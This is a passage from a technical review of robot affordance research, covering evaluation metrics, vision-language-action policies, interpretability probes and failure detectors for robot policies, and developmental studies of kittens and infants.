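*Similarity* adds up the smaller of the two values at each place:

similarity = Σ min(Pᵢ, Qᵢ)

This measure equals one minus the total variation distance, which Khetarpal and colleagues also use to define affordances. They compare distributions over the outcomes of an action, whereas this measure compares distributions over parts of a picture.

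*KL divergence* penalises a prediction for giving little weight to places where the truth has a lot, and lower is better:

KL = Σ Qᵢ ln(Qᵢ / Pᵢ)

*Normalised scanpath saliency* rescales the prediction to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages it over the true region. A score of 1 means the prediction there is, on average, one standard deviation above its mean for the whole image.

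Suppose an object has four regions, and the true values are 0.5 for each of the first two and 0 for the others. Prediction A is 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Prediction B is 1 for the first region and 0 for the others. The robot reaches for the region with the highest predicted value and breaks ties at random. For intersection over union, a region counts as predicted if its predicted value is above 0.25.

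| Measure | Prediction A | Prediction B |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection over union | 1 | 0.5 |
| Similarity | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| KL divergence (lower is better) | 0.22 | no upper limit |
| Normalised scanpath saliency | 1 | 0.58 |
| Robot success, gripper fits neither true region | 0% | 0% |
| Robot success, gripper fits only the first region | 50% | 100% |

Prediction A does better on all four image scores. But with a gripper that fits neither true region, it never leads to a successful grasp, despite its similarity of 0.8. With a gripper that fits only the first region, the other prediction outperforms A and succeeds every time. Image scores compare a map with the places people marked, so they don't measure whether a particular gripper would hold the object.

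*Robo-ABC* makes a related argument for scoring contact points instead of heatmaps, since a robot has to reach for a specific place. But its main measure, "success rate", is the share of predicted points that fall inside the labelled region, so a point can count as a success without a robot grasping anything.

Other metric names also have different meanings across papers, so scores with the same name may not be comparable. *GROW$^2$* (2026) divides the saliency total by the total of the true map, as in the table above. *Closed-Loop Transfer for Weakly-supervised Affordance Grounding* (2025) gives a formula that divides by the number of pixels in the whole image. Prediction A scores 1 under the first formula and 0.5 under the second. In *MoMa-Kitchen*, "SIM" means cosine similarity, while in most affordance papers it means the overlap defined above.

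### Reasoning models for affordance prediction

Some recent models use scores like these as a training signal. *Affordance-R1* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a vision-language model to read a question about an image, write out its reasoning, check it, and then mark a region with boxes and points. A separate segmentation model turns these into a detailed mask.

For each question, the model generates several answers, and training raises the probability of those that earn more than the group's average reward. The reward combines scores for the format of the answer, the overlap and distance between predicted and true boxes, the number of boxes, and the name of the affordance. Wang and colleagues gave the model no worked examples of reasoning to copy.

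They also rewrote the questions in an existing dataset. For example, the model has to work out where to put thumb and forefinger to pour wine into a glass, instead of being asked where the glass's stem is. Training on the new questions improved results on two datasets that the model had not trained on. On AGD20K, similarity rose from 0.30 to 0.36 and KL divergence fell from 10.79 to 9.73. The KL divergence is still high, probably because the masks have sharp edges that leave parts of the true region with almost no weight, as in Prediction B.

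*Embodied-R1* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to pointing more broadly, including pointing at the graspable parts of 105 types of tool. General models such as GPT-4o did poorly on these tests, and reinforcement learning worked better than training on example answers. In both projects, the models learn where people say a hand should go. A question about thumb and forefinger specifies a human hand, and the reward would be the same for a robot with only a suction cup.

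### Policies that predict affordances before they act

Several groups have built affordance prediction into vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are robot policies that start from a pretrained vision-language model and output motor commands.

In *CoA-VLA*, Li, Zhu and colleagues trained a VLA to predict up to four things before it moves: which object to handle, where to grasp it, where there is free space to put it, and a path that avoids collisions. The part of the network that produces motor commands receives these predictions both as text and as marks drawn on the camera images. The policy skips predictions it no longer needs, such as grasp points once it is holding the object. Existing models produced the training labels, and the paths came from tracking the gripper in recorded demonstrations. These labels show what worked in a demonstration, but not which other grasps or paths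 would have failed.

On seven tasks with a real robot arm, CoA-VLA's per-task counts add up to 66 successes in 77 trials, although the paper gives the total as 64. DiffusionVLA, the model it builds on, succeeded 59 times after training on the same data with ordinary reasoning text. With distracting objects or a changed background, CoA-VLA succeeded in 36 of 63 trials and DiffusionVLA in 28. With so few trials, gaps of seven or eight successes could be due to chance. On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, CoA-VLA averaged 79.8% and OpenVLA, an earlier VLA, averaged 76.5%. An earlier version of the paper, *CoA-VLA* (2024), reports 78.6% without the marks on the images, so most of that lead did not depend on them.

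Yu, You and colleagues (2026), in *AffordanceVLA*, split the task between three connected networks. One interprets the image and the instruction, another predicts affordances, and the last produces motor commands using the output of both. The affordance network makes three predictions:

- a compressed image of the target object
- a heatmap of where to touch it
- the object's 3D shape, position and orientation.

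The affordance network first trains on 8.8 million samples with boxes, points and similar labels. All three networks then train together on simulated robot data with automatically generated affordance labels, and finally on the target tasks.

The method's improvement over Pi0, the VLA it builds on, varied widely between tests. On LIBERO, success rose from 94.4% to 95.8%. On CALVIN, where a robot has to complete up to five tasks in a row in an unfamiliar setting, the average rose from 3.84 tasks to 4.33. On LIBERO-Plus, which changes conditions such as the lighting, camera and instruction wording, success rose from 45.5% to 62.9%. Pi0.5, a newer VLA, reached 84.2% on LIBERO-Plus without this method, though it started from a different base model.

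*AffordanceVLA* made its largest gains on a real robot. In one test, the robot had a drawer in view and was told either to pick something up or to close the drawer. *AffordanceVLA* succeeded in 87% of the pick-up trials and 100% of the drawer-closing trials, compared with 47% and 40% for Pi0. In another task, Pi0 often closed its gripper when it should have pressed the button on a toaster. Each success rate comes from only 15 trials, but many of the differences are large.

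### Affordances or extra spatial labels?

Affordance labels also give a policy a lot of information about where things are. If this spatial information alone explains the improvement, any detailed spatial labels might work equally well. Yu and colleagues ran several controls that bear on this question.

| Version of the model | LIBERO success | CALVIN tasks in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Pi0 | 94.4% | 3.84 |
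| Pi0 with the same simulated robot data, no affordance labels | 92.4% | 3.93 |
| All affordance labels, but no exchange between the three predictions | 90.3% | 3.89 |
| Affordance network frozen after the first stage | 67.1% | 2.83 |
| No image of the target object | 94.6% | 4.20 |
| No heatmap of where to touch | 93.2% | 4.13 |
| No 3D shape, position or orientation | 93.7% | 4.01 |
| Full model | 95.8% | 4.33 |

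Extra robot data cannot explain the result, since Pi0 gained little on CALVIN from the same data and did worse on LIBERO. The labels alone cannot explain it either. When the affordance network could not exchange information between its three predictions, it did slightly worse than the version without affordance labels, even though it had the same labels and training objectives as the full model. Yu and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from a structured representation and not from the amount of supervision. Their conclusion is reasonable, but blocking the exchange may also have damaged the network in ways unrelated to affordances.

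The ablations of single predictions suggest that the gains come from more ordinary spatial information. On CALVIN, removing the object's 3D shape and position reduced performance the most, by 0.32 tasks, compared with 0.20 for removing the heatmap of where to touch. On LIBERO, removing the heatmap had a slightly larger effect than removing shape and position. An object's shape and position are the same for every robot, so they are not affordances, even though a robot needs them to act.

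Yu and colleagues also hypothesize that affordance training helps the policy keep its ability to follow instructions, which training on motor commands alone might erode. This would fit the drawer and toaster results. They compare affordance training to training other VLAs to predict bounding boxes, but if predicting boxes has the same effect, the benefit doesn't require affordances.

A more direct test would replace the affordance labels with the same number of other spatial labels, such as the centres of the target objects, and keep the architecture unchanged. Yu and colleagues do not include this control. Another test would give the same policy two different grippers and check whether its heatmap moves to the parts each gripper can hold.

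Evidence also suggests that a policy can benefit from an affordance map without outputting one. *AffordVLA* (2026) trains a VLA's internal features to match those of an affordance model. In real-robot tests with 15 trials per model, this worked better than feeding affordance masks directly into Pi0.5. *Afford-VLA* (2026), a separate project, has the policy predict affordances explicitly and reports 97.4% on LIBERO. Several methods now score above 95% on that benchmark, so it does little to distinguish them.

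### Do better affordance scores mean better robots?

A few studies have measured affordance scores and robot success together. In *MoMa-Kitchen*, Zhang and colleagues compared four networks that predict where a robot should stand. The networks' predictions had cosine similarities to the true map of 0.52, 0.57, 0.59 and 0.70, and simulated robots placed at the top-ranked positions succeeded 54%, 56%, 60% and 72% of the time. Robots placed at random positions succeeded 8% of the time. Both measures rank the networks in the same order, but the true map was made from simulated robots' attempts at the same kind of task, so it is directly connected to what a robot can do, unlike heatmaps marked by people.

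*AffordanceVLA* compares models trained on different amounts of data. As the first stage grew from 3 million to 8.8 million samples, an affordance score combining all three predictions rose from about 73 to 85 out of 100, and success on LIBERO-Plus rose from about 57% to 63%. More data could have improved both independently, so this does not show that one caused the other. The affordance training also did little without the second stage. A version that skipped that stage reached 44.2% on LIBERO-Plus, slightly below the original Pi0.

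The strongest evidence against relying on such scores comes from *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned vision-language models on tasks meant to be useful for robots, then turned each model into a policy by the same procedure. Training on 1.4 million pointing examples improved a model's pointing by about 20%. Training on questions about robot trajectories, including whether an action would succeed, improved a model's score on such questions by 60%. Yet on the CALVIN benchmark, every policy built from a fine-tuned model did worse than the policy built from the original, though usually only slightly.

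The study traced part of the problem to the vision encoder, which turns an image into features. When the encoder was frozen during policy training, the policy succeeded in 27.6% of simulated tasks. Training the model to predict robot actions beforehand raised this to 45.7% if the encoder could change during that earlier training, but only to 28.0% if it could not. The earlier training used photographs of real robots, so the encoder cannot have improved by getting used to simulated graphics. The features that help a model answer questions about a scene seem to lack some of the information required for motor control.

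*Robobench* (2025) used the same procedure and found a more mixed pattern. Across eight vision-language models, affordance-related scores had the strongest association with policy success on LIBERO, while perception scores were more predictive on CALVIN. Eight models are few for comparing several groups of abilities, so this difference may not replicate. The results are also compatible with those in *VLM4VLA*, since models that are good at affordance questions may tend to make better policies in some settings even if training a given model on such questions doesn't improve its policy.

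All of these comparisons use simulated robots. *AffordSim* (2026) measures task success directly instead of relying on a substitute score. Its 50 simulated tasks require contact with a particular part of an object, and each task runs unchanged on five robot arms, with 100 attempts per evaluation. A method that predicts the same contact region for every arm can therefore do well on one arm and badly on another. Comparing its predictions with a single human-marked heatmap would not reveal this difference.

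## What do trained robot policies represent, and do they use it?

Most vision-language-action models do not output affordances. They learn by copying demonstrations that have no labels for which objects the robot could lift or reach. If such a policy represents this information, it must do so in its activations, so researchers have started to probe those activations and to change them while the robot is moving.

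### From images and words to motion

A VLA divides each camera image into small patches and the instruction into words or parts of words. It turns each piece into a token, which is a list of numbers (2,048 of them in the main part of Pi0.5). The tokens pass through a stack of layers. Each layer combines information from different tokens and adds the result to the numbers already in each list. The updated lists that a layer outputs are the activations that a probe reads.

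*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) describes two common designs. In OpenVLA, a language model writes the next action as if it were text. It produces seven tokens, one for each direction of movement, each axis of rotation and the gripper, and each token has one of 256 values. In Pi0.5, a vision-language backbone called PaliGemma processes the images and words, and a smaller network called the action expert produces the movement. The expert starts from random numbers for the next 50 actions and refines them in ten steps, reading from the backbone at every layer. The robot carries out some of these actions, takes new images and repeats the process.

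An experimenter can read any token at any layer, in the backbone or in the expert, and this choice affects what a result means. Activations near the output are already close to motor commands. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) found that, on a real robot, 57 to 59% of the variance in the expert's activations at the last refinement step just reflected the action the expert was about to output.

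A single number in an activation rarely has a clear meaning, because a network represents more quantities than it has numbers and so mixes several into each one. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate them. It is a small network that rewrites each activation x as a sum of learned directions u, called features, each with a strength α:

x ≈ b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₘuₘ

where b is a constant. Training penalises both the error of this reconstruction and the total of the strengths, so almost all the strengths end up at zero. For OpenVLA, Ahmed and colleagues rewrote activations of 4,096 numbers in terms of 16,384 features, with about fifty active at a time. Training uses no labels, so someone has to work out what each feature means from the moments when it is active. They can then test this interpretation by forcing the feature to a high value and watching what the robot does.

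### The basket that moved five centimetres

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) describe a fine-tuned VLA that puts a can of alphabet soup into a basket on command. When they moved the basket five centimetres to the left, the policy put the soup on the floor. The arm could reach the basket in either place, so achievable success hardly changed, but policy success fell sharply. In a benchmark they cite, moving the objects cut Pi0.5's success from 92–98% to 8–38%.

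The policy may lack information about where the basket now is, or it may have the information and not use it. Grant and colleagues favour the second explanation, partly because linear probes on the late layers of every VLA they tested reached over 99% accuracy. But these probes decoded the category of the prompt, such as a correct instruction or an empty one, not the position of any object. When they probed Pi0.5's action expert for the physical state, the probe explained only 45% of the variance. They also cite a rival account by Huang and colleagues, who saw the same collapse on real robots and attributed it to changes in the vision encoder during fine-tuning.

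Other evidence suggests that object positions are often decodable. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lu and colleagues decoded states such as object positions from most layers of OpenVLA with over 90% accuracy. But to show that a policy represents the basket's new position and ignores it, researchers would have to decode that position during failed attempts.

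The evidence that policies leave information unused is stronger for the instruction. When Pi0.5 was told *not* to do a task, it did it anyway in 97% of 30 trials, compared with 87% under the normal instruction. But it doesn't ignore language altogether. With an empty instruction, its success rate fell from 91% to 32% on tasks where the scene mostly reveals the goal, and from 93% to 6% on tasks where the scene allows several goals.

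Grant and colleagues also found where Pi0.5 uses the instruction. They replaced the instruction with filler words and added a single direction to those words' activations early in the backbone. The policy then completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 attempts, compared with 6 of 150 for a random direction of the same size and 139 of 150 for the real instruction. Information that a probe finds in the backbone can therefore control behaviour in one scene but have little effect in another.

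### Transplanting one task's activations into another scene

In the paper's best-known result, Grant and colleagues recorded the activations of Pi0.5's action expert while the policy did one task. They then gave the policy a different scene and instruction, and overwrote the expert's activations with the recorded ones at every step. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the arm's movements were closer to those of the recorded task than to those of the instructed task. The policy completed the instructed task only 2.6% of the time. With random directions of the same size, the movements were closer to those of the recorded task in 45.5% of 200 episodes, about chance.

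Other models gave weaker or less consistent results. The main measure leaves out steps where the movement was about equally close to both tasks, and for some models these are a large share of all steps.

| Model | Closer to the recorded task, near-ties excluded | Near-ties included |
|---|---|---|
| Pi0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 39.5% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% (from the gripper's velocity) |
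| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% |

Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy replays a motor program tied to fixed coordinates in the workspace, and that this explains the failure with the basket. The transplant is weak evidence for this. In Pi0.5, they overwrote the last two of the expert's 18 layers at all 50 action positions, so almost no information about the new scene could reach the motors. Their appendix reports that if the expert also starts from the same random numbers as in the recorded run, its output matches the recorded action exactly. The 99.6% is therefore close to what playing back the recorded motor commands would give. It shows that the last layers contain a specific movement, as expected so near the output, but not that the intact policy ignores its visual input.

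Their experiments on a real arm support the same conclusion. With a transplant, the arm carried out the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. Without a transplant, it never did. They then moved the target object 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recording. With the transplant, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials. Without it, the arm reached for the object in its new position, so the intact policy used the object's location in that setting.

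Ahmed and colleagues moved every object in four simulated tasks by up to 12 or 13 cm and rotated it by up to 45 degrees, and Pi0.5 still succeeded in 280 of the first 400 attempts. A policy that only replayed fixed movements could hardly do this. Pi0.5 does fail under small changes, but the failures seem to depend on the task and the layout. On one long task, it failed on every layout in one run of 25 starting layouts, but succeeded on 23 and 20 of 25 in the neighbouring runs.

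Interventions further from the motors are more informative. SmolVLA also has a backbone and an action expert. When Grant and colleagues transplanted activations recorded during one task into the expert, the arm followed that task in 79% of episodes, though it often reached for the wrong place. When they transplanted activations into the backbone, the arm followed the recorded task in 26% of episodes and tended to stall. They interpret this as the backbone selecting the goal and the expert producing the movement.

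### Features for grasping and carrying

Swann and colleagues used sparse autoencoders trained on Pi0.5 and OpenVLA to test whether the models' internal features are specific to particular demonstrations, as they would be if VLAs only stored movements from training. They called a feature *general* if it activated at the same kind of event across many different episodes, and *memorised* if it stayed active through one episode or a few similar scenes. They labelled 30 features by hand for each dataset, trained a classifier on statistics such as how many episodes a feature appears in, and used it to label the rest.

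| Policy | Fine-tuning data | Features | General | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | LIBERO Goal, ten simulated tasks | 9,389 | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| Pi0.5 | LIBERO, 130 simulated tasks | 7,175 | 2.6% | 97.4% |
| Pi0.5 | DROID, 1,545 real-robot tasks | 6,649 | 10.8% | 89.2% |

Few features are general, but some of those have a clear meaning. In Pi0.5 trained on LIBERO, one is active when the gripper grasps or releases an object, another while it carries the object, and a third when the gripper is lined up above an object before a grasp. All three appear in more than 99% of episodes, whatever the object or scene.

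Swann and colleagues then added two of these features to the activations while the policy ran, on three tasks each. When they increased the alignment feature, the robot moved above the target object and hovered there without picking it up. When they increased the carrying feature, it skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination, in one case pushing the basket out of the way. The features therefore influence behaviour in ways that fit their names. But because the robot set off with an empty gripper, the carrying feature seems closer to "move to the destination" than to "an object is in the gripper".

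Ahmed and colleagues dispute that the memorised share is large. Swann and colleagues averaged all the tokens of a frame into one vector before training the autoencoder, and a person inspected examples of each feature and named it. Ahmed and colleagues kept the tokens separate, chose names from a fixed list by rule, and kept a name only if it was right at least 90% of the time on new episodes. In OpenVLA, 15 to 31 features per set of tasks passed this test with names for the coming action, and 13 to 28 passed with names for the state of the robot or task. No feature passed in an untrained copy of the network.

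Grant and colleagues' results give some support to the objection to averaging. When they passed the activations of Pi0.5's action expert through an autoencoder, the policy still succeeded 81% of the time if the tokens were kept separate, but only 3% if they were averaged. Averaging also broke the policy in the early backbone layers, including the layer that Swann and colleagues steered. Still, a few dozen named features out of 16,384 can't provide an alternative to Swann and colleagues' percentages, because the other features might be memorised or might have general meanings that were not on the list. Swann and colleagues recommend using their percentages mainly to compare datasets.

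### Reading a quantity and controlling it

Sparse autoencoders find features that no one has specified in advance. Buurmeijer and colleagues instead chose known quantities, such as the robot's position or its next movement, and trained linear probes to read them from the model's activations. The probes recovered both the robot's state and its actions in OpenVLA, Pi0, Pi0-FAST and Pi0.5, though the state was generally easier to read.

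They also use the probe to control the policy. If the probe's weights are w and it currently reads r, the smallest change to the activations that makes it read a target value r* is

u = (r* − r) w / |w|²

The controller adds u to every token only when the reading falls outside the user's chosen range. If the user wants the gripper to stay above 15 cm and the probe reads 12 cm, the controller shifts the activations just enough to make the reading 15 cm. In simulation and on a real arm, this kept Pi0.5 within the chosen range more often while it continued to do its tasks, and added about 1% to the computing time.

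Swann and colleagues summarise earlier work by Häon and colleagues (2025), who interpreted units inside OpenVLA and Pi0-FAST by finding the words most closely associated with each unit, such as "faster" or "higher". Raising the activity of these units changed the robot's speed and how high it lifted its arm.

The formula guarantees that the probe's reading will change, but whether the robot's behaviour changes to match has to be tested. In one of Ahmed and colleagues' experiments, forcing a single named feature in OpenVLA to a high value moved the arm in the expected direction for twelve of fourteen kinds of motion. The share of steps in that direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. In Pi0.5's action expert, the same procedure moved the arm the opposite way. Raising a feature that was active almost only when the next movement was in the +x direction reduced the share of such movements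 from 36% to 6%.

Probes trained on labelled movements also gave the wrong directions, so the autoencoder was not the cause of the problem. The directions that best predicted the movement were different from those that caused it. If Ahmed and colleagues had relied only on a probe's nearly perfect accuracy, they would have correctly concluded that the information was present but misjudged its effect.

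### Can a policy's activations predict that it will fail?

If an affordance is defined by policy success, a policy that represented its own chance of success would come closer to representing an affordance than one that represents only movements. The nearest existing tests come from engineering work on alarms that detect when a robot is failing.

*SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on the final-layer activations of a VLA, using recorded attempts labelled as successes or failures. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes $P^2$*, use successes alone. They train a linear probe to read how much of the task remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end, and compare its reading with what a normal attempt would show at the same moment:

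alarm score = remaining share read by the probe − (1 − t / average length)

If successful attempts take 100 steps on average, a normal attempt has 0.4 of the task left at step 60. If the probe estimates that 0.7 is left, the score is the difference, 0.3, and the robot is behind schedule.

Bhardwaj and colleagues compared detectors on 600 simulated attempts by Pi0.5, half of them failures. The scores are ROC-AUC values, with chance at 0.5.

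| Detector | Reads | Needs examples of failure? | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image novelty (FAIL-Detect) | camera images | no | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Action uncertainty (FIPER) | planned actions | no | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Fine-tuned video model (Robometer) | camera images | yes | 0.92 | not tested |
| *SAFE*, better version | activations | yes | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Progress probe | activations | no | 0.91 | 0.90 |

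On familiar tasks, the activations add little to what a camera shows. Their advantage appears on unseen tasks, where the image detector drops to 0.67, but a detector that uses only the planned actions still reaches 0.84 there. *ActProbe* (2026) also uses only actions, on the grounds that a policy's internal features mix the scene's appearance with the policy's behaviour, which makes a detector hard to transfer between tasks.

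To test whether learning to act matters, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on PaliGemma, the network that Pi0.5 is built on, before any training on robot actions. This probe scored 0.88 at detecting failures, compared with 0.93 for Pi0.5. So most of the signal is available in a network that has never controlled a robot, probably because many failures are visible, such as a dropped object. Pi0.5 had also trained on thousands of demonstrations from the same simulator, so familiar images might explain some of its lead. But a probe on the fine-tuned video model, which had also trained on images from the simulator, scored only 0.81.

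The alarm score rises with elapsed time, which inflates both numbers. In the example above, an attempt still running at step 150 scores at least 0.5 even if the probe outputs zero. Failed attempts tend to run until time is up, so an alarm based only on elapsed time would catch many of them. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not include such an alarm among their baselines.

Ahmed and colleagues compared failure detectors for Pi0.5 with a rule based only on elapsed time. The rule raised an alarm when an attempt had lasted longer than 95% of successful ones, and it reacted a median of 158 steps after the failure began. A detector based on their named features reacted after 10 steps, and one based on the full activations reacted after 25. The two detectors separated failures from successes almost perfectly, with scores of 0.991 and 0.988. The activations must therefore contain information beyond elapsed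 time.

However, these are mostly measurements of failures that have already started. With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, the progress probe had detected none of the failures a quarter of the way through an attempt, 19% by halfway and 64% by the end. In a more demanding test, Ahmed and colleagues gave their detector only the opening frames of attempts by another policy, LingBot-VLA. It scored 0.72 on pressing a bell and 0.58 on lifting a pot, where most failures came after both arms had grasped the pot. Using the full activations gave scores of 0.63 and 0.60.

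Results on real robots are weaker. Ahmed and colleagues' main detector scored 0.70 on one task and 0.60 on another, with so few attempts that neither result is clearly above chance. Bhardwaj and colleagues report an average of 0.78 over six tasks for judging whether the robot had failed at a given moment, but the six scores they list average 0.72. Those scores range from 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy to 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, which is worse than guessing. Spilled beans take up little of the image, and the policy's actions may look normal during a spill.

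Some studies look for the signal in particular parts of the network. Grant and colleagues trained probes to predict success and reached a ROC-AUC of 0.97 for OpenVLA-OFT and an accuracy of 97.7% for one layer of GR00T. They give no baseline for the accuracy, and always guessing "success" might already do well because GR00T succeeds about 84% of the time. In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla trained probes to read the direction of Pi0.5's next action. The probes' confidence was the strongest sign of failure they found, ahead of signals from the gripper, and it was a weaker sign when the probes were trained on random labels. This may be because the policy's activations represent its next movement less clearly when it is about to fail, rather than because the policy estimates its chance of success.

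*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) poses a task closer to predicting an affordance. Its probe has to predict both that a failure will occur and what kind it will be, including on tasks it was not calibrated on.

These detectors let an engineer read the information from outside, but none shows that the policy itself uses it. The closest thing to a causal test is work by Miao and colleagues, which Grant and colleagues describe. Shifting one layer's activations towards those typical of successful attempts made three VLAs succeed more often. This links the activations to success, but the shift may work by making the movements more like good ones, without the policy using any estimate of its chance of success.

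### Which of these studies test affordances?

Only the failure detectors measure any of the three quantities that "affordance" can refer to, and the one they measure is policy success.

| Study | What it reads or changes | Affordance tested |
|---|---|---|
| Grant and colleagues, prompts and transplants | instruction, goal, movement | none |
| Swann and colleagues | grasping, carrying and other task phases | none |
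| Buurmeijer and colleagues | robot state and movement | none |
| Häon and colleagues | speed and height | none |
| Ahmed and colleagues, named features | movement, contact, task phase | none |
| Failure detectors | whether an attempt is failing | policy success, usually once the attempt is under way |

In Pi0.5 trained on DROID, Swann and colleagues found two features that might carry information about whether an object fits the gripper. One is active when the target object is visible between the gripper's open jaws. The other is active during pinch grasps of thin objects and about half as strong for wider ones. Both might equally reflect what the wrist camera shows and how far the jaws are open. Swann and colleagues also mention "task-level affordances" in describing a feature for grasping chess pieces in one office, which responds more weakly to chess boards elsewhere. They did not compare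 pieces the gripper could hold with pieces it could not, so this is evidence only of recognising chess sets.

A direct test would vary the gripper as well as the objects, much as Warren compared short and tall people, and read the activations before the arm makes contact. It would also include objects that the gripper can hold but the current policy usually drops. If a probe groups these objects with ones too wide for the gripper, it is detecting whether the policy is likely to succeed, but if it groups them with objects the policy holds reliably, it is detecting whether the gripper can hold them.

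## Does an agent's competence shape its features?

To find out whether a robot policy's features came from learning to act well, researchers have to compare policies that differ in competence, which is how reliably a policy achieves its goals over a stated range of tasks. Probing a finished policy is not enough. Psychologists have run similar comparisons on animals and infants since the 1960s, and their results suggest why competence might matter.

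### Kittens in a carousel, infants on slopes

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark, except for three hours a day in a lit carousel. In each pair, one kitten walked freely and pulled along the other, which was kept from walking, so both saw much the same things. *Rediscovering Richard Held* recounts that after eight weeks they tested the kittens on a visual cliff, which has a shallow edge on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The active kittens told the two sides apart, but the passive ones showed no sign of doing so. The passive kittens also failed tests of blinking and of placing their paws by sight. Held and Hein concluded that visual skills develop only if the animal moves itself.

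*Where Is the Action in Perception?* describes the objection that both kittens could have had the same visual experience of the cliff, and the passive one could have lacked only a mapping from what it saw to how it should move. In a neural network, the visual features would be the same and only the later layers, which turn them into motor commands, would differ. The passive kittens may also have paid less attention, so a later replication let some of them control when their automated cart moved.

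Karen Adolph followed infants as they learned to crawl and tested them on slopes. Lobo and colleagues report that as the infants crawled better, they also judged better which slopes they could manage, and that better judgement in turn improved their crawling. But when the same infants began to walk, they had to learn to judge the slopes again.

In *Decisions at the Brink*, Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph (2016) tested 30 infants at drop-offs of different heights while their mothers encouraged or discouraged them. Novice walkers went over the edge more often than experienced crawlers, and fell while trying to walk down impossibly high drops. Both groups were 12 months old, so age cannot explain the difference. Experienced walkers, at 18 months, were more cautious than the novice walkers.

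Skill and experience normally grow together, but some infants experience moving around without having much of the skill. In a "moving room", the walls slide while the floor stays still, and infants who can crawl respond to the movement of the side walls. *Do Balance Demands Induce Shifts in Visual Proprioception in Crawling Infants?* notes that infants who have moved around in wheeled walkers or powered vehicles respond in the same way, even though these devices hold them up and so require little balance. One explanation in the paper is that repeatedly experiencing how the view changes as they move may be enough to produce this response.

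### Three routes from skill to features

An artificial agent's skill could be connected to its features in at least three ways. Suppose the 45 cm robot is learning to drive through a 60 cm doorway.

The *training signal* may favour some features over others. If the robot earns a reward only for getting through the gap, training strengthens any feature that helps it do so, such as the gap's width. A network trained on the same images with a different objective, such as compressing them, could learn different features.

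An agent's competence also changes the data it collects. A skilled robot drives through a doorway and sees the room beyond, while a novice mostly sees the door frame from close up. These images could shape the features of any network trained on them, whatever its objective. The skilled robot also records few collisions, which is a separate problem for world models trained on its successes because they have few failures to learn from.

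Finally, policy success is a *changing target* because it rises during training. The robot might get through 20% of the time early on and 95% of the time later, although achievable success is close to 1 throughout. A network would have to update a representation of its own chances as it improved, but not a representation of whether its body fits.

When a concept's labels depend on the agent's behaviour, they change as the agent learns, which also affects how researchers should probe for it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracks two such concepts in a game-playing agent. The researchers saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps, and trained new probes on each copy's own behaviour. The agent's representations of both concepts appeared early and improved slightly over the rest of training.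 If the researchers had used the finished agent's labels throughout, an early copy that accurately represented its own poor plans would have scored badly.

### Learning to act compared with learning to see

*Divergent representations of ethological visual inputs* (Lindsay, Merel and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated experiment similar to the carousel experiment. A virtual rodent had learned by reinforcement learning to climb out of a bowl, jump over gaps, look for orbs in a maze, and tap an orb twice with the right delay. The researchers then trained seven other kinds of network, with the same architecture as the visual part of the rodent's network, on images from its exploration. Four learned to predict labels for the reward, the current task, the body's orientation, or all three. Two learned to reconstruct the image, and one learned to judge whether two images were consecutive. The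 study also included untrained networks with random weights.

They then showed 2,048 images to every network and compared which pairs of images each one represented similarly. On average, the reinforcement learning network was the least like the others. Each of its units also responded to fewer images. In its final layer, 22 independent directions accounted for 85% of the variation in activations. The averages for the other trained networks ranged from 1.3, for predicting reward, to 10.7, for one kind of image reconstruction.

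The images were roughly the same for all the trained networks, so this difference is evidence that the training signal matters. But the untrained networks' final-layer activations also varied in many directions, so reinforcement learning may have preserved variety that the other objectives removed, rather than created it. The study also included only one reinforcement learning network, but three of every other kind, so it can't show how much reinforcement learning networks differ from one another.

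A network that controls a 38-dimensional body might vary in many directions only because it is encoding the next movement. To check, Lindsay and colleagues trained networks to copy the rodent's actions. Networks given only images predicted the next action poorly. A network that also received the body's posture and movement explained about 40% of the variance, but it ignored the images completely. The researchers conclude that the rodent's visual features probably help it identify goals and plan further ahead. They varied the training objective rather than the rodent's skill, and they did not test whether the features distinguish gaps the rodent can jump from gaps it can't.

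Some evidence suggests that features for useful objects can develop without labels. In *Learning sparse and meaningful representations through embodiment*, Clay, König and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in a 3D environment where rewards were very rare, and it developed stable representations of doors. In *Fast Concept Mapping* (2021), a follow-up in the same maze, the agent had no external reward and learned only from curiosity. The agent's last hidden layer condensed the 84,672 numbers in each image into the activity of 256 units, about 91% of which were active at least once during the test. When plotted, these activations grouped by type of door and by the agent's action.

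So door features can form without a reward for completing a task. But this layer is the last one before the agent selects its action. If the agent walks forward whenever it sees a certain kind of door, images of those doors would group together even if the layer represented only the action "walk forward".

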